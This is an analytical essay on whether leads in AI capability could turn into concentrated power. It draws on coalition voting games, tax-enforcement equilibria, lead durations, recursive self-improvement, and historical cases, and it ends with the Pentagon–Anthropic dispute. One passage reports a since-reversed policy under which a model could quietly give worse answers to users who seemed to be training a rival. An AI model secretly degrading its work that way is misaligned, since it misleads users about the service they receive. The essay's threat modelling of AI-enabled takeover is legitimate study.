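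New capabilities also take a long time to reach most of society. Developers have to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change their routines, sometimes after waiting for a new law. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that nearly a year after the release of "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose sharply only when OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically. Air traffic controllers still work with mid-twentieth-century technology. Each delay gives customers, courts and legislators time to set conditions, so Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to focus more on how people deploy AI than on how fast its capabilities improve.

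Workers also keep some influence if a person has to answer for the work AI does. For example, an engineer who has to approve a surveillance system can refuse. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking the code and being accountable for it. AI now writes most of the code, but the number of employed engineers is still growing. The interviewer, Yascha Mounk, replies that new companies could organise themselves around AI from the start and need far less human judgement.

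*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that Donald Trump is powerful because he gets his authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, which has little to do with how well he would play a strategy game. But a ruler with obedient machines to carry out orders could govern with much less legitimacy.

Slow adoption protects more against mass unemployment than against someone who wants to seize power, because millions of firms have to adopt AI before it transforms the economy, while a coup might need it in only one army. Controls on a system also don't bind the people who set them. Hospital directors who bar a model from ordering drugs, for example, can lift that restriction whenever they like. Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that people will control AI, which leaves open who those people will be.

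### Changes to the argument in 2026

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. They also thought their argument would hold even if this happened, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems themselves.

Narayanan was more cautious by July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine learning researchers, he calls the framework correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still doubts that anything a company achieves in its lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

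In November, Kapoor and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL with their colleague Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast society changes. They describe institutions as a source of stability that needs "serious reforms" to keep working. They now plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research. In their first tests it couldn't, and expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers.

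Recursive self-improvement matters more for power than for jobs. A developer whose AI improves its own successors doesn't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to change their routines, because all the work happens inside one company. If the AI improved quickly, the developer could gain a large lead before outsiders had adopted the previous model.

### When rivals can outvote a leader

Institutions mostly limit people within one country. A state that pulled ahead of the others would instead have to fear its rivals, who might balance against it by joining forces or building up their own strength to stop it from dominating. A simple voting game helps show how big a lead has to be before balancing fails.

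Suppose three parties hold all the strength in the world between them, and any group with more than half of it wins. The Shapley value, devised by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, measures how often each party makes the difference. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, a party's Shapley value is the share of all possible orders in which its arrival takes the coalition past half of the total strength.

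If three parties hold 45, 30 and 25% of the strength, none can win alone but any two can win together. The second party to join therefore always turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third, and the leader has no more power than the weakest party despite being almost twice as strong.

If they hold 51, 29 and 20%, the leader wins alone, and the other two can't win even together. The leader makes the difference in all six orders, so six more points of strength have raised its Shapley value from a third to one, which means it has all the power.

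| Shares of strength | Leader's Shapley value | Each rival's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 30 and 25 | 33% | 33% |
| 45, and eleven rivals with 5 each | 75% | 2% |
| 51, 29 and 20 | 100% | 0% |

A company can be far ahead of its nearest competitor and still lose to an alliance of competitors, so the lead that matters is its lead over all rivals combined.

In the middle row, however, a leader with 45% needs only two of its eleven small rivals to win, while the rivals need all eleven to win without it. If the twelve join a coalition one at a time, the leader turns it into a winning one by joining anywhere from third to eleventh, which is nine of the twelve possible positions. So a leader can gain power by keeping its opponents divided, without increasing its own share.

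The game assumes that allies can combine their strength without losing any of it. Real allies mistrust each other, run incompatible systems, and hope someone else will do the fighting. In the first row of the table, two rivals with 55% between them face a leader with 45%. If they lose more than 18% of their joint strength to such problems, the leader is stronger than the two combined. If the loss is 20%, any leader with more than 44% of the total can beat everyone else combined. If the loss is half, the leader needs only a little more than a third. AI might make it easier to monitor allies and make binding promises, but Trammell and Patel call this a tenuous hope.

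Side payments also affect whether a coalition holds. Suppose the winners share a prize of 100. If the two weaker parties agree on 50 each, the leader can offer one of them 60 to switch sides. The party left out can then make a better offer to either of the others, and a new offer can upset any division of the prize. A leader with income from elsewhere could end the bidding by offering more than the whole prize, which the third party can't match. This would be worth doing if winning once made the next contest easier.

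Strength also comes in several kinds that can't simply be added together. A state with nuclear weapons may be too weak to win a war but still able to inflict more damage than victory would be worth to any rival. We have to look at history to see how often real rivals have overcome these obstacles.

### Why rich people pay taxes

Law within a country also depends on a coalition. Trammell and Ho observe that when one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others in effect organise against him, because their taxes fund the legal system that makes him pay. They keep paying because the same system would punish them if they stopped. This is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing their behaviour alone.

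Suppose 100 equally rich people each owe $10 million in tax, and $1 million of each payment goes to courts and police. Making one person pay against their will costs $4 million. If one person refuses, the other 99 provide $99 million for enforcement, and the refusal fails. The courts and police can handle up to 20 refusers, because the other 80 people provide the $80 million needed. With 21 refusers, they need $84 million but have only $79 million.

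The law can therefore protect poor people without any threat from them, as long as the rich expect each other to comply. But if everyone expected everyone else to refuse, nobody would pay, the courts would have no money, and refusing would make sense. Both patterns sustain themselves, and the numbers alone don't determine which one a society will have.

Concentration makes the good pattern harder to keep. If one person grew as rich as 25 of the others combined, and cost as much to subdue as 25 people, collecting from that person would cost $100 million. The other 99 provide only $99 million, so that person could refuse to pay even without allies. Someone no richer than the rest could do the same with an army of robot guards, if it raised the cost of collecting by as much.

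Trammell and Ho point out that the same reasoning could guarantee payments to the public without a law. Robot owners might cooperate only with owners who made an annual gift to everyone else. Trammell and Ho don't recommend relying on this, because a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could end it. A tax law can fail in the same way, but it is written down, and judges and officials have the job of applying it. An owner who wants to stop paying has to defy or replace them, which gives the other owners more warning.

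### People who already live on transfers

Trammell and Ho cite present-day evidence that such an arrangement can support people whose work has little market value. Essentially every developed country makes large transfers to poor, disabled and, above all, elderly people, including pensioners who will never work again.

One reply is that these people have other sources of influence. Elderly people often vote at higher rates than the young. The Census Bureau found that 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in the 2020 American election, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. They also have working relatives, who would otherwise have to support them and who expect to grow old themselves.

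A comparison with foreign aid supports this reply. According to OECD figures, rich countries spend about 8% of their national income on public pensions and about a third of 1% on aid to poorer countries. Many recipients of aid are much poorer than any pensioner in those countries, but they have no vote there and few relatives. Votes explain only part of the gap, because people also feel more responsible for their fellow citizens. Generosity and law matter too, since some people receive expensive care even though they can't vote and have no family to speak for them.

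Full automation would not remove all of this protection at once. People would keep their votes at first, and most would have relatives who owned something. But nobody would have working relatives, and owners would not expect to need the system later, so they would lose that reason to pay into it. Pensions show that individuals can receive support without being useful, but not that a whole population could stop being useful and still be secure, because every government that pays pensions needs millions of the people who want them to continue.

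### Power from disruption

People whose labour isn't needed to produce something may still be able to block its supply. In September 2000, British lorry drivers and farmers, who played no part in making petrol, blockaded fuel depots to protest against the tax on it. Thousands of petrol stations ran dry within days, and the government froze the tax in November.

Trammell and Patel think popular power could outlast the power to strike. They compare the end of work with the decline of physical labour, after which some people started going to the gym to get the exercise their jobs had once provided. A society might likewise have to deliberately create the popular power that work used to supply. They want people to have enough of it to demand a say in laws and in who gets what, but hope it would not be enough to cripple the world.

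It is hard to give many people access to advanced AI without also giving them the ability to cause a catastrophe. If a million people each had a weapon that could cause one, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would use it that year would be about 63%. If ten governments had such a weapon instead, and each was a thousand times as likely to use it as one of those individuals, the chance would be about 1%.

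Strikes and blockades are safer because they need many people to take part, so one angry driver can't stop a country's fuel supply. Trammell and Ho's kill switches would also be safer if a machine stopped only when many citizens told it to, though its owner might still disable the switch.

### Whether one coalition should hold the lead

Dispersing AI systems is also dangerous. If many people can run a model that helps to design a virus or break into a power grid, some will misuse it. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the labour market but considers AI abnormal for reasons like these. He supports extraordinary government action against the risks, including limits on what companies may release.

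Kapoor and Narayanan answer him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They concede that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. But they argue that keeping dangerous models out of circulation would fail, because rivals can match the best systems within months and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. To keep the policy working, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and perhaps license every release. The draft treaty on superintelligence, by contrast, treats advanced chips as the bottleneck.

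Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from attacks. Laboratories that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can pay for security testing of hospitals and schools. Free tools that find software flaws automatically have helped both attackers and defenders for years, but defenders had deeper access to their own systems. Adjusting to these tools was still painful, because for a time 15-year-olds could bring down large websites.

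Other writers would rather have one body in charge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system. A singleton could end arms races and stop anyone from using a catastrophic weapon, though Bostrom doesn't claim that every singleton would be good. Amodei proposed a partial version in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In his "entente", a coalition of democracies would secure a lead in AI by controlling the supply of chips. It would use that lead to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that joined.

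In the voting game, the United States' allies lose their influence if the entente wins completely. Suppose the United States has 40% of the world's strength, its allies 20% and their opponents 40%. The allies can influence the United States because their leaving would cost the entente its majority. If the entente then wins so completely that its opponents no longer count, the United States has twice the strength of its allies combined, and the allies have no other side to join. They would therefore have the most influence over how the entente used its lead before that lead was secure.

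Even if the winner were kind, everyone else would live at its mercy, as a slave does under a kind master. Power also tends to change the people who hold it, partly because they no longer depend on anyone whose disapproval might restrain them. Most people behave decently in a society where others have similar power and everyone needs something from someone else. A project that expected to dominate the world would not be restrained by this mutual dependence, and it would attract people who wanted to control the world.

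Having several AI projects would restrain power better than having one, though a small number of projects could collude. Alternatively, a single project could train the best model and license it to many companies on equal terms, but whoever granted the licences would still control access. A single project might not be worse overall, because many competing developers may find it harder to agree on strict safety standards.

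Letting a few companies control access to advanced AI has drawbacks even if the purpose is safety. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* criticises Anthropic for a policy, since reversed, that could quietly worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. The essay objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to set it. It argues that safety comes from correcting errors, as in aviation and medicine, so outside researchers need to work at the frontier too. It proposes a research commons funded by public and philanthropic money, but acknowledges that this could not match the largest laboratories' budgets. Such a commons could find flaws in the leading laboratories' systems but couldn't overrule the laboratories' decisions.

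The choice between dispersal and concentration depends mostly on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. If hospitals can patch their software as fast as attackers find holes in it, dispersal is safer, because no one has to trust a single holder. If one person could kill millions and no defence existed, it would be better to restrict that ability, even though someone would need the authority to do so. Restricting a few dangerous abilities concentrates much less power than restricting the best models for every use.

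### When the checks would fail

A coalition can't restrain a leader who becomes stronger than all its members combined. Suppose a leader starts with 30% of the world's strength and its rivals share 70%. If the leader's strength doubles every four months and theirs every eight, the leader overtakes their combined strength in just under ten months. If the rivals lose a fifth of their strength to poor coordination, this takes about seven months. A tax haven that attracted most of the world's robots could overtake the rest of the world in the same way, though more slowly.

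Institutions can also fail against a weaker opponent if they act too slowly. Narayanan told Persuasion that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to respond to social media after it began to have massive effects. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires many agencies to work together and that the American federal government is not known for doing this well. They want to repair the normal policymaking process, but the next few generations of AI may arrive before that repair is finished.

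Courts and regulators can restrain a company before they reach a final decision. A judge who needs two years to rule on a company's conduct can order it to stop in the meantime, and a regulator can require permission before a system goes into use. These measures work in time only if the company obeys them or someone can enforce them at once. If a company could seize power in two weeks, the police would have to be able to shut down its data centres within days, even if it resisted.

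## Whether a lead in capability lasts

Courts, regulators and rival states need time to restrain whoever leads in AI, so the length of a lead matters. From early 2024 to mid-2026, no publicly ranked AI model led for much more than three months. But the rankings include only systems that outsiders can test. The cost of keeping up has also risen steeply, and AI has begun to do part of the research that produces the next model.

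### How often the top model changes

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used record of who leads, combines more than fifty tests into a single score. Epoch AI estimates how hard each test is by comparing models that took several of the same tests, and gives more credit for success on harder ones. It set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

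OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and from then until mid-2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

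The lead changes hands less often between companies than between models, because a company sometimes replaces its own top model, as OpenAI did when o3-pro replaced o3. Globaia counts 12 changes between companies in a later version of the index, when the top score had reached 174. GPT-4 held the lead until February 2024, so companies have since kept it for about three months on average.

Some of these changes were too small to mean much. On 31 March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead from o1 with 144.6 points to 142.7. The 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's table overlap (142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini and 140.9 to 143.7 for o1), so Gemini may not have been the better model. OpenAI's o3 replaced it 16 days later. Turnover like this suggests that the leading companies are nearly level, but it is weaker evidence of how long a company with a large advantage would keep it.

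The most capable models were still closely matched in November 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second on its index that month, while Kan and colleagues ranked it first on their professional tasks.

### How quickly others catch up

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the leading companies can no longer keep to themselves any ability that the best open-weight models have. Epoch AI calculates how long these models take to match the index score of the best closed ones. Since January 2026 they have taken four months on average, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The true gap may be larger, because some evidence suggests that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to the tests.

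The average gap is 8 points, which is larger than we would expect from a four-month lag. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point rise takes almost seven months. The two measures probably differ because the top score rises in jumps. Just after a jump, a follower can be only a few months behind and still be much weaker.

Falling prices also suggest that others can catch up. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of running AI models on the same tests over time and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 on the best model today will cost about $460 to $580 in four months and $100 to $200 in a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that prices fell more than tenfold between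 April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks.

These prices are for a fixed level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues warn that developers achieved much of the progress in test scores by using more expensive models. A full run of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, cost about $2,174 on Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. People with little money can therefore buy last year's best capability cheaply but may never be able to afford the current best. Rich customers could stay ahead of poor ones even if every developer sold to everyone.

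### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. A second railway between the same towns, for example, would double the cost of the track without carrying any more passengers. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable AI models tends toward natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) find in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the AI supply chain are already monopolies or oligopolies.

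Economists and lawyers who expect a monopoly usually give two reasons. Training a model is very expensive while answering a question with it is cheap, so the biggest seller has the lowest average cost. The developer of a popular model also collects more data from users, which it can use to improve the model and attract more users.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the cost of training matters only in relation to the size of the market. They suggest that a model might cost $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run for all its users, and bring in over $10 billion. One company would then spend $6 billion to supply everyone. Two companies would spend $7 billion in total, only 17% more, because each has to train its own model. Customers may gain more than that from competition. If running the model cost just $100 million, two companies would spend 91% more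 than one, and the market would be much closer to a natural monopoly such as a railway.

Goldstein and Salib also think a company can follow the leader cheaply. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published V3, a much better model that it trained for just over $5 million. Critics object that this figure leaves out the research behind V3, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. Capability also rises slowly with computing power, so a company that spends much less than the leader can still get close.

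Goldstein and Salib think user data matters less than it used to. Developers now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Progress then depends on engineers who can build good problems and virtual workplaces, which doesn't require a billion users. Goldstein and Salib admit that user data could become important again for jobs that a model has to learn in the real world, such as an electrician's.

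Google is the best historical example for those who doubt that a lead in capability lasts. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Google also had money and data centres, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

But the cost of following a leader depends on how fast the leader's spending grows. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a training run now and $4 billion on another in a year's time. If the cost of matching a given model keeps halving every eight months, a follower can by then match the first model for about $350 million, or 9% of what the leader spends on the second run.

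| How far behind the follower stays | What it must spend, compared with the leader at the time |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 45% |
| 6 months | 30% |
| 1 year | 9% |
| 2 years | 0.8% |

A small company can therefore stay two years behind the leader, but only a very rich one can stay within six months. The rich company's bill, like the leader's, quadruples every year. At its current rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year, 30% of which is $12 billion. That figure overstates the barrier, since much of Anthropic's computing serves customers and a follower can save money by copying. Even so, Goldstein and Salib's argument seems to work better for a market with many sellers of good models than for one with many companies at the frontier.

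Even if Goldstein and Salib are right about the market, AI companies could still have a lot of power. In one of their scenarios for 2045, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, automate about 6% of the world economy between them, and earn profit margins of only 1%. They still call these companies "immensely powerful." Low profits would stop the owners from getting much richer than everyone else, but the companies would still run systems that much of the world depended on. The essay also leaves chips and cloud computing out of its main analysis, and they acknowledge that those markets are more concentrated than the market for models.

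### Leads that the public can't see

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its lead began about seven months before anyone outside the company could measure it. If one company uses every new model internally for four months before releasing it, and its rival releases at once, the first company is four months ahead when their public models tie.

Developers now withhold more from the public than they used to. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users in the spring of 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that independent testers couldn't evaluate its successor, Mythos 5, because Anthropic didn't release that model to the public either. They could test only Claude Fable 5, the public version with extra safeguards. When those safeguards block a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. This happened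 on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, so Fable 5's score partly measures Opus 4.8.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The public version described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* refuses advanced hacking requests. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of the same month and also restricted access at first. Both companies cite safety, which is a good reason to restrict a model that can break into hospital systems. Whatever the motive, these restrictions mean that the tests used to rank models miss the abilities that would matter most in a conflict.

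Restricting access to a model can also make a lead last longer. Without access, a follower can't use distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers. Fable 5's safeguards also screen for distillation. But a company that restricts access too much loses customers to rivals, so complete secrecy would suit a government project better than a business.

### How a lead in time becomes a lead in strength

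A lead of a given length gives a larger advantage when the ability grows faster. If an ability grows by a factor of *g* each year, a leader who is *t* years ahead is stronger by a factor of *g* to the power *t*. An ability that grows 8-fold a year doubles every four months, so a four-month lead makes the leader twice as strong. If the ability grew 1,000-fold a year, the same lead would make the leader ten times as strong.

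| Growth in a year | Seven weeks ahead | Four months ahead | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 1.3 times as strong | 2 times | 8 times |
| 30-fold | 1.6 times | 3.1 times | 30 times |
| 1,000-fold | 2.5 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

The first row is close to recent experience. When Epoch launched its index, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of task length, meaning the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. At 14 points a year, task length would grow about 7-fold each year. By the same conversion, an open-weight model 8 points behind the leader can handle tasks about a third as long.

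The 30-fold row uses a different measure. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) combined growth in computing power with better training methods and better ways of using a finished model. They concluded that the best models improve as if developers were multiplying training computation more than 30-fold a year. The models don't become 30 times as useful each year, because capability rises much more slowly than computing power.

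None of these factors translates directly into power. A rival with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of its model, which might make up for a twofold disadvantage in sorting documents. The extra copies wouldn't help much in finding a software flaw that only the better model could detect. A seven-week lead could therefore be decisive in finding software flaws but hardly noticeable in sorting documents.

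### When AI does AI research

A leading developer might extend its lead by using its best model to build the next one. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September it said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

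OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. They also had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

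Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, and simple arithmetic suggests why. If AI does 26% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job takes 74% as long, so progress is 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half of the work. Writing code is also only part of research. If it used to take up 30% of researchers' time and AI now does 80% of it, researchers save 24% of their time and work about 1.3 times as fast. They may then have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

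This could change quickly once AI does most of the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total output of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster. Suppose people contribute 100 units of research and AI contributes 1, with human effort growing by 4% a year and AI effort growing tenfold. The total rises by 13% in the first year, 83% in the second and more than fivefold in the third.

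AI can speed up AI research, but the research problems also get harder. Suppose a company's AI takes a year to double its own research speed. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the next one also takes a year, and the pace of improvement stays constant. If each takes three times as much work, the next one takes 18 months, and later doublings take longer still. If each takes only one and a half times as much work, the next one takes nine months, the one after that takes under seven, and the doublings keep getting faster until chips, electricity or the limits of software slow them down.

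In that last case, the gap in capability keeps growing even if the lead in months stays the same. A follower that was six months behind and copied nothing would start with AI about three quarters as fast as the leader's. After three and a half years, the leader's AI would be about five times as fast as the follower's, and five months after that, about a hundred times. This is the most direct way for a short lead to become a lasting one. The figures published by Anthropic and OpenAI aren't yet enough to determine which case applies, because they measure how much work AI does but not how much harder each new improvement is to find.

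### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A developer's lead could also last by turning into a national economic lead. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output, and AI makes its economy grow by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. The country would produce more than all other countries combined after 4.7 years, and 77% of world output after ten.

Those numbers depend on everyone else missing out on AI. If the rest of the world also grows faster, the leader needs more time:

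| Growth in the rest of the world | Time until the leader outproduces it |
|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.7 years |
| 15% a year | 9 years |
| 25% a year | 28 years |

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that once machines can do all work, a larger economy will also grow faster, because output can buy more machine workers, who produce more output. Suppose one bloc produces 60 units and another 40, with initial growth rates of 6% and 4% a year, and each bloc's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. After 15 years the first produces 600 and the second 100, so the larger bloc's share has risen from 60% to 86% without any war or theft.

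Trade weakens this argument for a country that starts with only a quarter of the world's output, because the other countries could trade with one another and grow faster as a bloc. Davidson therefore thinks a country or alliance needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others. The United States and its allies already have that much. He also thinks the United States could pass half on its own if AI raised its share the way the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's, which grew eightfold.

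But no country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to replace, for example, the machines for making advanced chips that the Dutch company ASML builds. Davidson suggests that a sudden break might cut everyone's output by two-thirds, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. But the damage might not be equal, since some countries depend on imports much more than others. A leader could also break away gradually and accept somewhat slower growth in the meantime.

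Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Chinese developers built DeepSeek-R1 by copying and improving on American training methods. Buyers can take a robot apart to learn how it works, and customers who rent a model can train their own models on its answers. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. German engineers might use American AI to learn how to build better robots in German factories, and if several American companies compete to supply the AI, the Germans could keep most of the gain. Goldstein and Salib's competitive market would thus make it harder for America to outgrow everyone else.

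A government could stop these sales, but only by holding back its own companies. Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world if it tried hard to block copying, but he doesn't know whether it would. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrets will be easier to keep once AI systems have replaced the human researchers who might leak them. He expects even a small country with a large enough head start to win, unless others attack it or impose a severe trade embargo.

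Energy and materials also limit how fast the leading country can grow. In the 30% example, the country's output grows to about three and a half times its starting level before it overtakes the rest. If its electricity use grew in proportion, it would have to add two and a half times its present electricity supply in under five years. China took roughly 16 years after 2005 to expand its electricity generation by the same proportion. Output could grow faster than electricity use if most of the gains came from software, but robots and factories also need metal, and a new copper mine can take more than ten years to open. If the country imports copper instead, its suppliers can demand something in return.

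A single company would have an even harder time overtaking the rest of the world. Davidson imagines one with $1 trillion of machines and a nine-month monopoly on the best AI. Its stock of machines would have to double every month to exceed the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital owned by everyone else before rivals caught up. He had estimated that each doubling would take about a year, so the company would need almost nine years, but he later became more open to faster growth.

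Outer space could make an economic lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that was far ahead when large-scale solar power in space became possible might claim most of the rest. Others could no longer catch up by copying its technology, because they would lack the energy to use it.

### How to tell when leads begin to last

The most useful measurement would be the time between one developer finishing a system and the next developer finishing an equally capable one. It should include systems that companies withhold, and testers should run every system with the same safeguards switched off and the same computing budget. This requires access inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators in, and the evaluators could publish the gap without revealing how the systems work.

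If the gap between the leading system and its rivals grew from four months to eight and then sixteen over successive generations, leads would have begun to last. Evaluators would also have to publish how much more the leading system could do, because the gap in months would not show whether that advantage was growing. If the gap stayed at four months while annual growth in ability rose from 8-fold to 1,000-fold, the leader's advantage would grow from twofold to tenfold.

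Until someone publishes such figures, the best public sign of a lasting lead would be one company leading by more than the margin of error for over a year while open-weight models fall further behind. The company would also have to keep its lead through at least one new generation of its rivals' models, because GPT-4 led for a year and then lost its place.

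## Whether capability becomes power over governments and populations

A developer that stays ahead for years may still have to switch off its best model when a government tells it to. To turn a capable system into power over people who resist, its holder needs four other things:

1. Compute and energy. The system has to run on a scale that matches the task, which takes chips and electricity.
2. Legal permission, or at least no authority that is willing and able to stop the holder.
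3. Physical force, or protection from it. Data centres have known addresses, and police can enter them.
4. People or machines that carry out orders. A model can find a spy or a software flaw, but someone still has to make the arrest or install the repair.

A holder who lacks one of these has to get it from someone else, who can ask for something in return. Governments usually have the law and the police, while developers have the models and rent much of their computing power.

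### Large economies that lost

A country's size can be a poor measure of its power. Qing China had the world's largest economy and roughly 800,000 soldiers on paper when it went to war with Britain in 1839, while the British force numbered about 20,000 at its largest. But the British had iron steamships that could tow sailing warships up rivers. In July 1842 they took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangtze, and cut the route that carried grain to Beijing. The next month the Qing agreed to open five ports, give up Hong Kong and pay 21 million silver dollars.

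Britain had all four things on the list: coal for its steamers, better guns, soldiers (many of them recruited in India), and political permission. It barely had the last, since a House of Commons motion against the government's China policy failed by nine votes. The Qing had far more people and output, but they had spread their troops across the empire to keep order and couldn't gather them against British forces that could choose where to land.

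In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley uses China's defeats to argue that scholars overestimate the power of poor, populous countries when they measure it by total output. That measure doesn't subtract what a country must spend to feed, police and protect its own people. Suppose two countries each produce 100 units, one with 100 people and the other with 20, and each person needs 0.6 units to live. The first country has 40 units left for other purposes and the second has 88.

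Nobody records this surplus directly, so Beckley approximates it by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. He tested the measure on disputes and wars involving great powers over the past 200 years and found it predicted outcomes better than total GDP or the usual index of military and industrial resources. It also improved the statistical fit of most of the recent studies he re-ran.

The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates show how much difference this makes for China and Britain:

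| Year | China's GDP compared with Britain's | China's GDP × GDP per person compared with Britain's |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 6.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 1850 | 3.9 times | Equal |
| 1870 | 1.9 times | 0.3 times |

Beckley's measure is much more accurate than total output, but it still ranks China ahead of Britain in 1842, when Britain won the First Opium War. It is a rough measure of surplus and can't account for the advantage a few steamships gave Britain on one river.

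Computing power can mislead in the same way as GDP. A developer that uses nine tenths of its chips to serve customers has one tenth left for anything else, and it can't easily drop the customers, because they pay for the chips.

Another political scientist, Jeffrey Ding, concludes in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rose more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than by inventing it or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook everyone in productivity because it had many more mechanical engineers who could put machine tools to use in ordinary factories. In the 1980s Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. It didn't, Ding argues, because computers spread faster through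 American businesses, helped by universities that trained more software engineers.

If AI follows this pattern, the country with the best model will gain little until millions of firms can use it, and a rival with a slightly worse model and more engineers could do better. But Ding explains productivity changes over decades. Britain could beat China in 1842 with a few armed steamers on the Chinese coast, without having steam engines in every workshop. His evidence therefore counts against the idea that a lead in AI quickly makes a country richer than its rivals, but much less against the idea that a lead could win a short conflict.

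### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has been the most direct test so far of an AI developer's power against its own government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that the law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

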